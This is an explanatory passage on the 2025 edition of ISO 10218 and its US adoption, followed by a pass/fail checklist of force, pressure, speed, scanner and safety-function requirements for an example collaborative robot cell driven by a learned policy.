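ISO published the new edition of ISO 10218 in early 2025. The United States adopts the standard as R15.06, and *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (The Robot Report, February 2025) reported that American and Canadian versions of the new edition were due later that year. The 2018 American test methods refer to the older edition, so a US integrator should state in the test report which edition of each document applied.

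According to SICK's interview, the old standard often required performance level d for everything, whereas Part 2 of the new edition sets a level for each safety function according to the risk. The robot's own functions in the example cell still need level d because the arm is in Class II. For functions the integrator adds, such as a scanner or a limit on grip force, the risk assessment determines the level.

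### A checklist for the example cell

The cell passes only if it meets every condition. The speeds are set for a worker who may reach towards the arm at 1 m/s, and the integrator has to lower them if the measurements show that they are too high.

| What to check | The cell passes if |
|---|---|
| Reach | The test program cannot bring the gripper, the cup or the elbow up to head height, and a screen stops the worker from leaning over the trays |
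| Speed near people | The safety controller holds the arm to 0.17 m/s up to 15 cm above the trays and to 0.25 m/s higher up |
| Pinned hand, force | At every test point the peak stays below 280 N and the force after half a second below 140 N |
| Pinned hand, pressure | The peak stays below 380 N/cm² and the lasting pressure below 190 N/cm² |
| Push against the body | The arm cannot trap the worker against a shelf or wall, or its lasting push stays below 110 N |
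| Finger in the gripper | Force stays below 140 N and lasting pressure below 190 N/cm², through a safety-rated limit or a motor too weak to exceed them |
| Scanner | From 1 m/s, with the heaviest load and in the posture with the longest stopping distance, the arm stops within 0.4 seconds and 25 cm |
| Safety functions | The robot's own functions reach level d, the others reach the level in the risk assessment, and the checksum matches the test report |
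| Independence from the policy | Commands from the policy's computer can neither change a safety setting nor make the arm exceed one |
| Trapped person | The worker can get free after a stop, for example by releasing the brakes |
| Restart | After a stop, the controller discards the old action chunk and the first movement is slow |
| Learned detectors | They can only slow or stop the robot, and the cell is safe without them, or a notified body has approved them |
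| Records | The file contains the readings for each contact, the network version and the changes that require a new measurement |
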